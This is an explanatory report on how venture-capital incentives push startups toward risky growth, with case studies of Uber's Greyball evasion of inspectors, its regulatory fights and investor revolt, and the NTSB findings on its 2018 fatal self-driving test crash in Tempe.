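# Venture-Funded Growth and Safety Shortcuts at Startups: Uber, Theranos, WeWork, Juul and the Lessons for AI Developers

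## How venture capital rewards fast growth

Venture capital firms pool money from outside investors, buy stakes in startups and earn most of their profit from a few large successes. In the United States, they back fewer than 1% of new companies, yet nearly half of the companies that go public have had venture funding, according to *Adventure Capital* (Pollman, 2024).

Uber, Theranos, WeWork and Juul were hypergrowth startups, young companies that spend venture investors' money to expand much faster than their own revenue would allow. Pollman's article cites them as examples of the scandals, governance failures and disputed products that have raised concern about harm to customers, employees and the wider public. It also discusses artificial intelligence. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said in 2023 that he preferred to keep the company private so that stock-market investors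 could not limit his decisions. Whether venture funding itself pushes companies to cut corners depends a good deal on how the investors get paid.

### How a fund makes its money

Most of a venture fund's money comes from pension funds, university endowments, insurers and wealthy individuals. These investors, called limited partners, supply the cash and leave the choice of companies to the venture firm. The firm charges them a yearly fee, typically 2% of the money they have committed, and keeps about 20% of any profit but takes no share of a loss. In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, Broughman and Wansley (2023) compare this profit share to a stock option, which is worth more when the possible outcomes are more extreme.

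A venture fund usually runs for ten to twelve years, and by the end the firm has to turn its shares back into cash. The two main ways to do this, which investors call exits, are selling the startup to another company and listing its shares on a stock exchange. A family business can satisfy its owners by earning a steady profit for fifty years, but a company like that doesn't help a venture fund unless somebody wants to buy it.

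Venture funds rely on a few very successful exits to cover the losses on their other investments. Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, published data from one large investor in many funds, showing that about 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns. The most successful funds also had more losing investments than the others. Broughman and Wansley describe a fund that bets on twenty startups and does superbly even though nineteen fail, because the last returns sixty times its cost. If the fund invested one unit in each startup, it tripled its money, from 20 units to 60. Rescuing two of the failures so that each returned its cost would raise the total only to 62.

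Startups receive venture capital in rounds (a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on), each large enough to last twelve to twenty-four months. Founders and investors agree on targets for that period, and the investors can decline to fund the next round if the company misses them. A missed growth target can therefore put a startup that still loses money out of business within a year or two.

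Venture investors get preferred stock in return for their money, while founders and employees hold common stock. Preferred stock carries a liquidation preference, which normally lets its holders take back everything they invested before common shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or closes. Broughman and Wansley describe the case of Trados, a translation-software company that sold for $60m. Three managers received $7.8m under a bonus plan that the board had adopted, the venture investors received the other $52.2m, and the common shareholders got nothing. Trados had recently made a record quarterly profit of $1.1m, but its investors no longer expected a large success, and one of them told his partners that he was spending little time on it. A Delaware judge later found that the directors had dealt unfairly with the common shareholders, but he let the sale stand because the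 company had no realistic chance of growing enough to give their shares any value.

### Who controls the board

Investors also bargain for seats on the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive and approves large spending. Contract terms may let an investor veto a sale or a new share issue. Ewens and Malenko (2025) point out in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* that an investor needs votes on the board to initiate either one.

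Ewens and Malenko tracked the boards of 7,780 startups from 2002 to 2017. At the first financing, founders and other executives most often hold a majority of board seats (47% of companies). By the fourth, investors hold a majority in 62% of companies. In between, many companies go through a period when neither side has a majority and an independent director casts the deciding vote.

Investors now take control of startups later. Among startups that first raised money in 2003, investors controlled 60% of boards after the second round. For those that first raised money in 2013, the figure was about 25%, and founder control had almost doubled. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this decline in investor control and found that it has persisted. Founders have control when their voting or board rights let them outvote or block investors. Shares with extra votes can also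 give them control. Generally, fewer than 10% of venture-backed companies that listed in the 1990s and 2000s had such shares, compared with around 30% more recently. Founders also keep their jobs longer. A study from the mid-1990s found that 40% of founding chief executives had lost the post within 40 months, whereas about 15% of companies first funded between 2004 and 2014 had an outside chief executive after four years. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ.

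Part of the reason is that founders gained bargaining power, because investors had more money to put into the same founders' companies and startups needed less of it. Ewens and Malenko test the effect of needing less money by looking at Amazon's launch of rented computing in 2006, which spared many young companies the cost of buying their own machines. Investor control of boards fell in the industries that gained most from the service, relative to other industries.

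Even investors with board seats may not act together. Pollman (2019), in *Startup Governance*, shows that each funding round adds shareholders with different terms and interests, and that a venture firm can both protect its own stake as a shareholder and, through its director on the board, look after the whole company.

### Do investors restrain founders or push them?

For about thirty years, the standard view was that venture capitalists restrain founders, an idea William Sahlman set out in 1990 and other scholars developed. In this view, investors know less about a startup than its founders do, and the founders may waste the money or work less hard once they have it. Funding in rounds, preferred stock and board seats let investors monitor the founders, stop funding them and, if necessary, replace the chief executive. Sahlman and his successors recognized that founders might be tempted to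 gamble because their shares pay out only after the liquidation preference, but expected the investors on the board to restrain them.

Broughman and Wansley think investors push founders to take risks, rather than the reverse. An investor with twenty startups can afford to have nineteen fail. A founder has only one company, often with most of their wealth and reputation tied up in it, and so would rather play safe. As the venture investor Josh Kopelman put it, "I sell jet fuel, and some people don't want to build a jet." In Broughman and Wansley's account, investors use their board seats to persuade cautious founders to adopt high-risk plans, and offer them protection in return. They let founders sell some of their shares before the company is sold or goes public. They also promise to keep founders in their jobs when the company struggles, though this promise rests more on the investors'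 reputation than on a contract. Founders Fund, the firm led by Peter Thiel, has ruled out replacing founders at all. If the startup fails, investors arrange a soft landing, such as a sale to a larger company that hires the team.

A numerical model in the article shows how preferred stock can lead a cautious founder to choose a risky plan, and how selling shares early makes that plan more attractive. A startup needs $20m. The safe plan produces a company worth $12m, $20m, $25m or $75m with equal chances, for an average of $33m. The risky plan produces nothing half the time and otherwise $50m or $150m with equal chances, for an average of $50m. If the investors hold common stock, the founder picks the safe plan. If they instead hold preferred stock with a $20m preference, the founder gets nothing when the company is worth $12m or $20m. The safe plan then loses most of its appeal, and the founder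 switches to the risky one. The founder's payout now averages $30m, but it is so uncertain that the founder values it no more than a guaranteed $12.75m. Selling $2m of shares early, if the first stage goes well, raises that value to about $15.2m without changing the average payout.

Broughman and Wansley chose these numbers to make the contest between a strict investor and a lenient one close, and they say that other numbers could change the results. Their model also uses a kind of preferred stock, less common since 2008, whose holders get their money back and then share in what is left. Holders of ordinary preferred stock must choose between getting their money back and taking a share of the whole. With that kind, the founder's incentives are less clear and could favour caution in some ranges.

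Direct evidence is harder to find because outsiders do not hear what investors say in board meetings, but one lawsuit provides some. In March 2015 the board of Good Technology, a maker of security software for mobile devices, turned down an $825m offer because it expected a stock-market listing to value the company at $1bn or more. The listing never happened, and BlackBerry bought the company that September for $425m. Common shareholders sued. The judge refused to dismiss the case before trial, citing evidence that the directors' own financial interests had made them "more risk-seeking than a loyal fiduciary". The parties settled for $52m, so no court ruled on the claim. The case is consistent with investors holding out for a very large win. It is weaker evidence that investors persuade executives to do the same, because the chief executive held options that paid only at a high price and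 also wanted to hold out.

Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, has a simpler explanation for the retreat from monitoring. He thinks investors go easy on founders for fear of losing the next big deal. Broughman and Wansley accept that competition matters, but they also explain why investors don't compete just by paying more for their shares. A higher price leaves the founder holding more of a single risky company, which a cautious founder values well below its expected value, while an early share sale or a secure job removes some of the risk. This is a good argument for cautious founders, but a founder who is already eager to gamble doesn't need to be persuaded. In that case, what matters is that investors have given up the power to say no.

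Investors may also favour risk because of the cost of exit, regardless of the founder's attitude to risk. Norbäck, Persson and Tåg (2024) model this effect in *Risky Business*. Suppose one plan yields 100 or nothing with equal odds and another yields a certain 50. An owner who means to keep the company is indifferent between them. An owner who must sell, and who pays an exit cost of 10 only if the company succeeds, expects 45 from the gamble and 40 from the certain plan. In their model, bank loans also encourage risk, since a failed company does not repay, but venture capital encourages it more.

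### Blitzscaling

The best-known advice to grow fast, however inefficiently, comes from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock, who coined the word blitzscaling. In Greylock's *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup*, he defines it as a choice "to prioritize speed over efficiency in an environment of uncertainty". In practice, the company spends wastefully, hires with less care and acts before it knows basic facts such as what a new customer costs. According to the Computer History Museum's *Blitzscaling*, which reports on a December 2018 talk, Hoffman's reason is that in more and more markets only the first and biggest company wins. In those markets, reaching a large scale first matters more than starting first.

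The advice extends to known dangers. In *Why the best entrepreneurs let fires burn*, Hoffman recommends that companies deliberately neglect some problems to attend to others, but warns that a problem left too long will do harm. LinkedIn ran for six years without a standby database. SurveyMonkey, an online survey company, turned out to have no backups of its customers' data. PayPal, where Hoffman was an executive, absorbed the cost of card fraud itself and put off dealing with illegal payments until the problem had grown.

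These cases differ greatly in who gets hurt. PayPal paid for the card fraud, but illegal payments can harm people who never dealt with PayPal. Economists call these losses external harm, meaning damage to people outside the deal between founders and investors. A company that blitzscales in medicine or transport may take a safety shortcut by skipping, weakening or delaying a check that protects customers, workers or the public. Hoffman says a first product should embarrass its makers without leaving them "ashamed or indicted", and that synthetic biology calls for tighter control of risk. Some startups go further and practise regulatory entrepreneurship, which means building a business whose plan depends on changing the law, often by operating before the law allows it.

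### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a startup can follow a cautious plan, with a 50% chance of becoming worth $40m, or a fast plan, with a 5% chance of becoming worth $1bn. If either plan fails, the startup is worth nothing. The fast plan also has a 20% chance of causing $200m of harm to outsiders, who receive no compensation. The founder owns 20% of the shares and values money by its square root, so each extra million counts for less than the one before.

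| | Cautious plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the company (what the investor compares) | $20m | $50m |
| Average harm to outsiders | none | $40m |
| Average value to society | $20m | $10m |
| Founder's score | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Founder's score with a $3m early share sale | not on offer | 2.36 |

The investor prefers the fast plan, but the cautious one is better for society. The founder would also choose the cautious plan, out of self-interest. If the founder values each outcome at the square root of its payoff in millions of dollars, a 50% chance of $8m scores 1.41 (0.5 × √8), while a 5% chance of $200m scores 0.71 (0.05 × √200). But suppose the investor offers to buy $3m of the founder's shares now, on condition that the company takes the fast plan. The founder would then have $3m even if everything failed, and the fast plan's score would rise to 2.36 (0.05 × √203 + 0.95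 × √3), above the cautious plan's 1.41.

That calculation generously assumes that the founder keeps the full 20%. If the investor instead takes 6% of the company for the $3m, which is what that stake is worth on average under the fast plan, the fast plan scores 2.24 and the founder still switches to it. If the investor takes no shares, the founder switches only because the money is tied to the fast plan. With the same $3m available under either plan, the cautious plan would win again, by 2.52 to 2.36.

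The example assumes limited liability, so investors and founders can lose no more than they put in. It also assumes that the harm never costs the company anything through fines, lawsuits or lost customers, and that neither the investor's nor the founder's reputation suffers. Having courts make the company pay for all the harm would change little on its own. If the harm were equally likely whether the company succeeded or failed, the investor would bear the cost only in the 5% of cases that end in a $1bn company, because a failed company has nothing to pay with. The average value of the fast plan would fall from $50m to $48m. An insurer that charged the expected $40m in advance would change the investor's choice. So would damage to the investor's reputation that cost more than $30m in future deals.

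Broughman and Wansley likewise argue that at real startups, some harms appear only after the investors have sold, and others fall on the public because the company responsible can no longer pay. But outsiders can also gain, and the example leaves those gains out. Venture money helped pay for memory chips and synthetic insulin, which benefited far more people than the shareholders. If the fast plan brought outsiders an average benefit of more than $10m, it would be better for society too.

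## Uber's evasion of transport regulators and the removal of Travis Kalanick

Uber began in San Francisco in 2009. Its app lets people hail a ride from a nearby driver, and the company takes a share of each fare. When it expanded, most large cities already issued few taxi licences, often set fares by formula, and required insurance and checks on drivers. Uber argued that taxi law did not apply to it because it was a technology company that connected private drivers with passengers. It opened without a permit and bet that by the time officials acted, too many voters would be using the service for anyone to ban it.

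In Portland, Oregon, Uber's strategy of launching without a permit worked in under five months, according to the dates in the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017). Uber launched in December 2014. The city ordered it to stop and sued, and Uber withdrew on 21 December. A task force then recommended a trial period for ride-hailing companies, and Uber returned with a permit on 24 April 2015. Permanent rules took effect in January 2016.

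Investors' money helped Uber attract customers. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), Uber entered 31 countries in 2014 alone, undercutting taxis with steep discounts and attracting drivers with bonuses that it later cut. When officials fined the drivers, Uber often paid. In its share prospectus, Uber (2019) called these payments a gesture of goodwill and said that, together with drivers' legal costs, they could reach millions of dollars. A company funded only by fares would have struggled to both subsidise rides and pay fines.

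### Too big to ban

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2016), Barry and Pollman treat Uber as the most famous example of a company whose plan depends on changing the law. Older companies also lobbied, but mostly to protect a business that was already legal. American carmakers fought fuel-efficiency rules, for example, but were not founded on a plan to repeal laws that made carmaking unprofitable or illegal. By contrast, Airbnb needed cities to relax their limits on short lets, and Tesla needed states to let it sell cars without a dealer. While traditional lobbyists seek quiet access to officials, these regulatory entrepreneurs make the dispute as public as they can and mobilize their customers against whoever resists.

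Uber's model campaign was in New York in 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to cap the growth of its fleet. Uber offered free rides to a protest at City Hall and used its app to rally drivers and passengers, who sent more than 20,000 emails in five days. It also added a "de Blasio" button to the app that showed users a 25-minute wait, supposedly the result of the mayor's plan, and then a petition to sign. The city dropped the cap.

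The method needs a product that people will miss, a way to reach them directly, and growth fast enough to outpace the regulator. Kang points out in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* that popularity only works against a government that has to win elections. It doesn't deter a competitor with the right to sue. Taxi companies did sue to force cities to regulate Uber and its main American rival, Lyft, but courts largely dismissed the claims.

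In 2015, a German court banned Uber's services that used non-professional drivers. By 2019, the company listed Argentina, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Spain among other countries that had blocked, capped, suspended or forced changes to its ride business.

### How Greyball worked

Uber was most exposed to enforcement in the first weeks after a launch. An inspector could order a ride like any customer, then fine the driver or impound the car when it arrived. Uber used a software tool called Greyball to keep inspectors from catching drivers this way.

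Uber first identified accounts that probably belonged to officials. Its system looked for ride requests made near enforcement agencies. According to current and former employees quoted in Reuters' *Uber Is Under Investigation By the Justice Department* (2017), it also checked whether a payment card came from a credit union that police officers used and searched social media profiles for signs that the customer worked in law enforcement. The New York Times, which revealed the system in March 2017, reported that staff also watched for people who repeatedly opened and closed the app near government offices.

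Uber then attached a short piece of code to the suspect's account. After that, the official saw a different version of the app, which might show cars that did not exist or no cars at all. If a real driver accepted the request anyway, Uber sometimes phoned the driver to end the trip, according to the Times report described in *Uber Has Reportedly Evaded Authorities With a Secret Program* (Vanian, 2017). The Times reported that Uber had used this method in cities including Boston, Las Vegas and Paris, and in Australia, China, Italy and South Korea.

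Greyball was part of a wider programme for refusing rides to people who broke Uber's terms of service, and some of its uses were legitimate. In several countries, taxi drivers and others had attacked Uber drivers, and the tool could hide a car from someone who meant harm. Uber at first defended the whole programme on these grounds, including its use against "opponents who collude with officials on secret 'stings'". Within a week, AP reported, Uber banned the use of Greyball against regulators. The Times also reported that a senior executive, Uber's general counsel, had approved the tool.

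### What Portland found

Portland's transport bureau had unusually good evidence, because one of its inspectors had sworn a statement at the time. On 5 December 2014 he booked four Uber rides outside a concert hall within half an hour, and all four drivers cancelled. After the Times report, Uber admitted tagging 17 accounts in the city and blocking 29 ride requests. The bureau matched 16 of the accounts to government officials. Uber's lawyers said it had used Greyball "exceedingly sparingly". The numbers are small, and only three of the tagged people had tried to book. But Uber used the tool from 5 to 19 December and left the city on the 21st, so it was hiding from inspectors for nearly all of its illegal launch.

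The bureau also examined whether the evasion had continued after Uber became legal. It compared inspections in the city, where officers hailed cars through the app and Uber could have chosen which drivers they met, with inspections at the airport, where officers walked up to waiting cars. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to inspectors, the city results should have been better. The results did not differ markedly, and the bureau found no sign of evasion after April 2015, though it acknowledged that it could not prove there had been none.

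Other regulators were much less able to check. The bureau sent questions to sixty agencies across the United States and heard back from seventeen, of which only eight carried out street inspections. Seven of the seventeen had suspected that a ride-hailing company was using such software, and four said they had evidence of it. Agencies with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so these figures can't give a national rate.

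Uber at first withheld the Greyball software and the written instructions for using it, as reported in Willamette Week's *Uber Declined to Provide "Greyball" Playbook or Software* (2017), and the city of Portland prepared a subpoena. The city closed the case in September 2017 without a fine. City commissioner Dan Saltzman said investigators had found no evidence that Uber was still using Greyball, and Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities* (2017) suggests that Uber's compliance with the subpoena probably helped. By then, Uber had operated legally in Portland for more than two years.

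The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation, and a grand jury in Northern California demanded documents on how Greyball worked and where Uber had used it. Uber's 2019 prospectus still listed government inquiries into the tool. No public charges followed over Greyball, and the end of the inquiry was not publicized as its opening had been. Two other federal matters are easily confused with this one. In January 2020, Uber disclosed that the department had closed an investigation into alleged payments to police in Indonesia and other countries, according to the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse, a database of foreign-bribery cases. A later non-prosecution agreement concerned a data breach that Uber had concealed in 2016.

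### The Uber Files

In July 2022 the Guardian and its partners began publishing stories based on the Uber Files, more than 124,000 leaked company documents from 2013 to 2017, when co-founder Travis Kalanick ran Uber. *Uber broke laws, duped police and secretly lobbied governments, leak reveals* (Davies, Goodley and colleagues, 2022) introduced the files. Mark MacGann, who had been Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe and took part in many of the leaked exchanges, soon identified himself as the source.

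ICIJ found that Uber had also shown officials the false app in countries the Times had not named, including the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Spain, Bulgaria and Russia. Staff in Denmark discussed drawing zones around police stations where the app would work properly only for people an Uber employee had cleared.

The documents also described a "kill switch" that staff could use when inspectors raided an office. It cut the office's computers off from the company's servers, leaving little on the laptops to seize. Uber used it during raids in France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Romania, Hungary and India. As police arrived at the Amsterdam office, Kalanick wrote, "Please hit the kill switch ASAP." His spokeswoman said that the switch deleted nothing, protected intellectual property and customers' privacy, and had the approval of Uber's legal department. That may be true, but during a Paris raid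 in 2015 MacGann told a senior colleague that access had gone immediately, so the police would get little, if anything.

Uber's lobbying was also far larger than outsiders had known. Executives proposed a global budget of $90m for 2016 and listed more than 1,850 officials, think tanks and citizens' groups to influence. They also used shares as a political tool, courting investors whose connections mattered more than their cash, including the French telecoms owner Xavier Niel, who put in $10m, and the luxury-goods owner Bernard Arnault, who put in $5m. "We don't need their money per se," MacGann wrote of Arnault, adding that he could be a useful ally in France.

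In one exchange about Paris in early 2016, where taxi drivers had been violent, executives discussed a counter-demonstration by Uber's supporters. Kalanick wrote, "I think it's worth it. Violence guarantee[s] success." His spokeswoman denied that he had ever suggested exploiting violence at the expense of drivers' safety, and questioned whether the documents were authentic. Uber acknowledged "mistakes" and said it had become a different company under Dara Khosrowshahi, who replaced Kalanick in 2017.

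### The case for breaking the rules

Kang, a law professor at Northwestern University, offers the most developed defence of Uber's strategy. Kang argues that many taxi rules protected existing cab companies from competition, and that voters had little reason to notice. A newcomer that asked permission first would probably have met the same rules, defended by the same companies. A newcomer that starts without permission in a legal grey area lets the public try the service, and the government then has to decide openly whether the old rule is worth keeping. Kang compares this process to a referendum. It can also lead officials to modernise the rules for the older companies.

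He does not claim that the newcomer should always win. Electric-scooter companies tried something similar and did worse. New York reversed its position in August 2018, three years after the "de Blasio" button, when the city council froze new licences for ride-hailing cars for a year. It went on to set minimum pay for drivers.

Uber's launches often fit this argument, but Greyball and the kill switch do not, because officials can't judge a service that the company hides from them, and the public can't vote on conduct it has never heard of. Private meetings with ministers don't give voters a say either. Even the 25-minute wait on the "de Blasio" button was a forecast by one side in the dispute, displayed as if it were an actual wait time.

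Uber did benefit riders. In a 2016 working paper, Peter Cohen, Robert Hahn and three colleagues estimated that, for every dollar spent on Uber's basic service, riders would have been willing to pay about $1.60 more. That came to $6.8bn across the United States in 2015. Uber rounded its price increases at busy times, so two riders in almost identical conditions might see different prices, one 1.2 times the normal fare and the other 1.3 times. The economists compared how many riders booked at each price to measure how sensitive riders were to price, and based their estimate on that. One of the five worked for Uber, which supplied the data. The estimate leaves out losses to taxi drivers, the cost of extra traffic, and any danger that riders did not know about when they booked.

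### Passenger safety

Some of the rules Uber avoided protected passengers. Many cities required taxi drivers to give fingerprints, which the authorities compared with criminal records. Uber relied on commercial checks of names and other personal details, which are faster but easier to fool. This was a safety shortcut, though fingerprint records have gaps too, and nobody knows how many assaults the stricter check would have prevented.

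Uber nevertheless advertised its checks as industry-leading. From 2014 it added a $1 "Safe Rides Fee" to trips on its basic US service, saying the money supported safety. Mike Isaac, the reporter who revealed Greyball, wrote in his 2019 book *Super Pumped* that the fee brought in nearly half a billion dollars, and that employees who had worked on it said its main purpose was to raise profit on each ride.

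The district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles sued over the advertising in December 2014. They later alleged that Uber's background checks had missed 25 drivers with serious criminal records, including one convicted of murder. Uber settled in 2016 for $10m, with another $15m payable if it broke the terms. In a separate class action over the fee, it agreed to pay riders $28.5m, later raised to $32.5m, and to rename the charge a booking fee. Both cases ended without a trial, so no court decided whether the claims were deceptive.

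Uber published its first count of assaults in December 2019. It had received 5,981 reports in the five most serious categories of sexual assault from US trips in 2017 and 2018, or about one for every 385,000 trips. The accused included passengers as well as drivers. Two later reports brought the total for 2017 to 2022 to 12,522, though the rate per trip fell. In August 2025 the New York Times reported, citing sealed court records, that Uber had received reports of sexual assault or misconduct on 400,181 trips over the same six years. Uber said about three-quarters of these involved less serious behaviour, such as flirting or comments about someone's appearance. Both totals exclude unreported incidents. They are compatible because the larger one covers more kinds of behaviour, but for years the public had seen only the smaller one.

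Uber won the first jury trial in the mass litigation over these assaults and lost the second. In September 2025 a San Francisco jury found that Uber had been negligent about safety but that its negligence was not a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. In February 2026 a federal jury in Phoenix awarded $8.5m to a woman who said that her driver had raped her. It held Uber responsible because the driver had acted as its apparent agent, but rejected the claims that Uber itself had been negligent or had designed its app defectively.

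### The investor revolt of 2017

Kalanick's downfall began with problems inside the company. On 19 February 2017 Susan Fowler, an engineer who had recently left Uber, published an essay about sexual harassment there and the personnel department's failure to act. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate its workplace. Over the next few weeks, Google's self-driving company Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets, a video showed Kalanick berating an Uber driver about pay, and the Times exposed Greyball.

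Holder's team delivered 47 recommendations, and the board adopted them all in June. The first was to move some of Kalanick's responsibilities to other executives, and others were to appoint an independent chair and strengthen board oversight. Kalanick, whose mother had died in a boating accident a few weeks earlier, announced on 13 June that he was taking leave.

A week later, two partners from Benchmark, one of Uber's earliest investors, brought Kalanick a letter demanding that he resign for good. First Round Capital, Lowercase Capital, Menlo Ventures and the fund manager Fidelity had joined Benchmark in the demand. Together the five firms owned more than a quarter of the company and held about 40% of the votes. That was not enough to dismiss him, but after several hours of argument he resigned as chief executive and kept his seat on the board.

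Benchmark then tried to weaken Kalanick's hold on the board. In August 2017 it sued him in Delaware over the power shareholders had given him in June 2016 to fill three new board seats. Benchmark had voted to grant that power, but now alleged that he had obtained its consent by concealing serious misconduct. Kalanick called the suit baseless. A judge sent the dispute to arbitration, so no court ruled on the fraud claim. While the dispute was pending, Kalanick filled two of the seats without consulting the rest of the board.

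An investment by the Japanese technology group SoftBank helped end the fight. SoftBank wanted to buy a large stake, and in October the board tied the deal to a change in voting rights. Every share would carry one vote, whereas some early shares, including Kalanick's and Benchmark's, had carried extra votes. When the purchase closed in January 2018, Benchmark dropped its lawsuit, and both Benchmark and Kalanick sold part of their holdings to SoftBank.

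Investors had not acted when Uber launched without permits. They had financed that strategy for years, and it was publicly known. Barry and Pollman described it in a paper that appeared online in March 2016. Uber later admitted a "prior failure to prioritize compliance" in its prospectus, quoted in Gizmodo's *Here's What Could Sink Uber, According to Uber*. Shareholders who bought at the stock-market listing sued, alleging that Uber had known its growth plan was illegal and counted the penalties as a cost of doing business. According to the law firm Goodwin, a judge repeated that description in a ruling, but judges take plaintiffs' allegations as true at that early stage, and the case later settled.

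By 2017, Uber's troubles threatened its early investors. Fines and angry regulators had been minor problems compared with the growth Uber gained, but now customers were deleting the app, executives were leaving, and federal prosecutors were asking questions just as those investors needed a stock-market listing to turn their shares into cash. Benchmark owned about 13% of Uber, worth nearly $9bn at the company's latest valuation of $68bn. With a stake that valuable, the fund had good reason to become more careful. SoftBank later bought most of its Uber stake at a price that valued the company about 30% lower. That gives a rough idea of what the early investors feared, though a large buyer of shares that are hard to sell would have wanted some discount anyway.

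Founder control also explains the delay. Bill Gurley, the Benchmark partner who thinks investors go easy on founders for fear of losing the next deal, sat on Uber's board until June 2017. Benchmark had agreed to give Kalanick more board seats a year before it tried to remove him. By then the investors could not simply outvote him, so they needed the scandal and Holder's recommendations to make his position untenable.

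But venture funding alone can't explain Uber's conduct. Lyft also grew on venture capital, competed for the same passengers and often entered cities before the law clearly allowed it. Lyft told Portland that it had never used software to avoid inspectors, and the city found no evidence that it had.

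## The fatal crash of Uber's self-driving test car in 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. Kalanick had resigned as chief executive nine months earlier, but Uber had set up the division that ran the car, the Advanced Technologies Group, under him in 2015. The division was created to develop self-driving cars, and by 2018 it employed more than 1,000 people.

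The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash in detail because Uber gave investigators the car's data.

### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle, with radar, cameras, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. An employee, known as the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The software had been driving for 19 minutes and was keeping to the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The road was dry and lit by street lights. Herzberg was crossing from the left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

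Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software predicted her path based on how it classified her. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated anything it could not identify as stationary. Uber had not programmed it to predict that people would cross outside a crosswalk. It could still have inferred from her movement that she was crossing, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

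The software also discarded an object's earlier positions each time it reclassified the object. It couldn't calculate speed or direction from a single position, so after each change it had no record that Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
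| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software classed the situation as an emergency. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. On that road, the Volvo could brake about 30% harder than the 7 metres per second squared threshold.

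In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. Uber had added it because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, and it expected the operator to deal with any real danger. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software would brake as hard as its limit allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking that hard could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked after the impact. The car had slowed slightly beforehand, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

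The one-second suppression of braking, the best-known detail of the crash, may not have decided the outcome. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at more than 30 mph because the software limited how fast the braking force could build up, and at under 20 mph without that limit. The software had lost far more time earlier. Uber later re-ran the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her.

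### The safeguards that Uber removed or lacked

The NTSB accepted that experimental software would make mistakes, but criticised Uber for having too few safeguards to catch them, even when they were easy to foresee. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber even trained operators for this with motorised dummies, yet the software it was testing did not account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

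Volvo's own safety system might have prevented the crash. It came as standard on the XC90, could detect pedestrians, and braked if the driver ignored its warning. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. These were real problems, but Uber and Volvo had solved them by the time testing resumed nine months after the crash.

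Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed course and found that an ordinary XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, which gives Volvo's result some independent support.

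Uber had also cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. At first, one watched the road while the other recorded the software's behaviour on a laptop. In September and October 2017, after fitting a tablet that made recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person. The company told the NTSB that this let it increase the number of test cars. Of the decisions in the NTSB's account, this one comes closest to a safety shortcut taken for growth. The second employee had not been there mainly to look for hazards and might also have missed Herzberg, but a colleague in the next seat would probably have deterred the operator from watching television on a phone.

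Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Eighteen is a small share of Uber's operators, who numbered 254 in Tempe alone, but Uber found them with very little checking. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash before the crash happened.

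Nobody at the Advanced Technologies Group worked full-time on assessing the risks of testing on public roads. The division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* lists company values that staff had for guidance, including "We have a bias for action and accountability". Days before the crash, a manager had warned Uber executives about the programme's safety.

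### Probable cause and safety culture

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure "to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed three contributing failures at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against their growing complacency. It attributed all three to the company's "inadequate safety culture". Two further factors were insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

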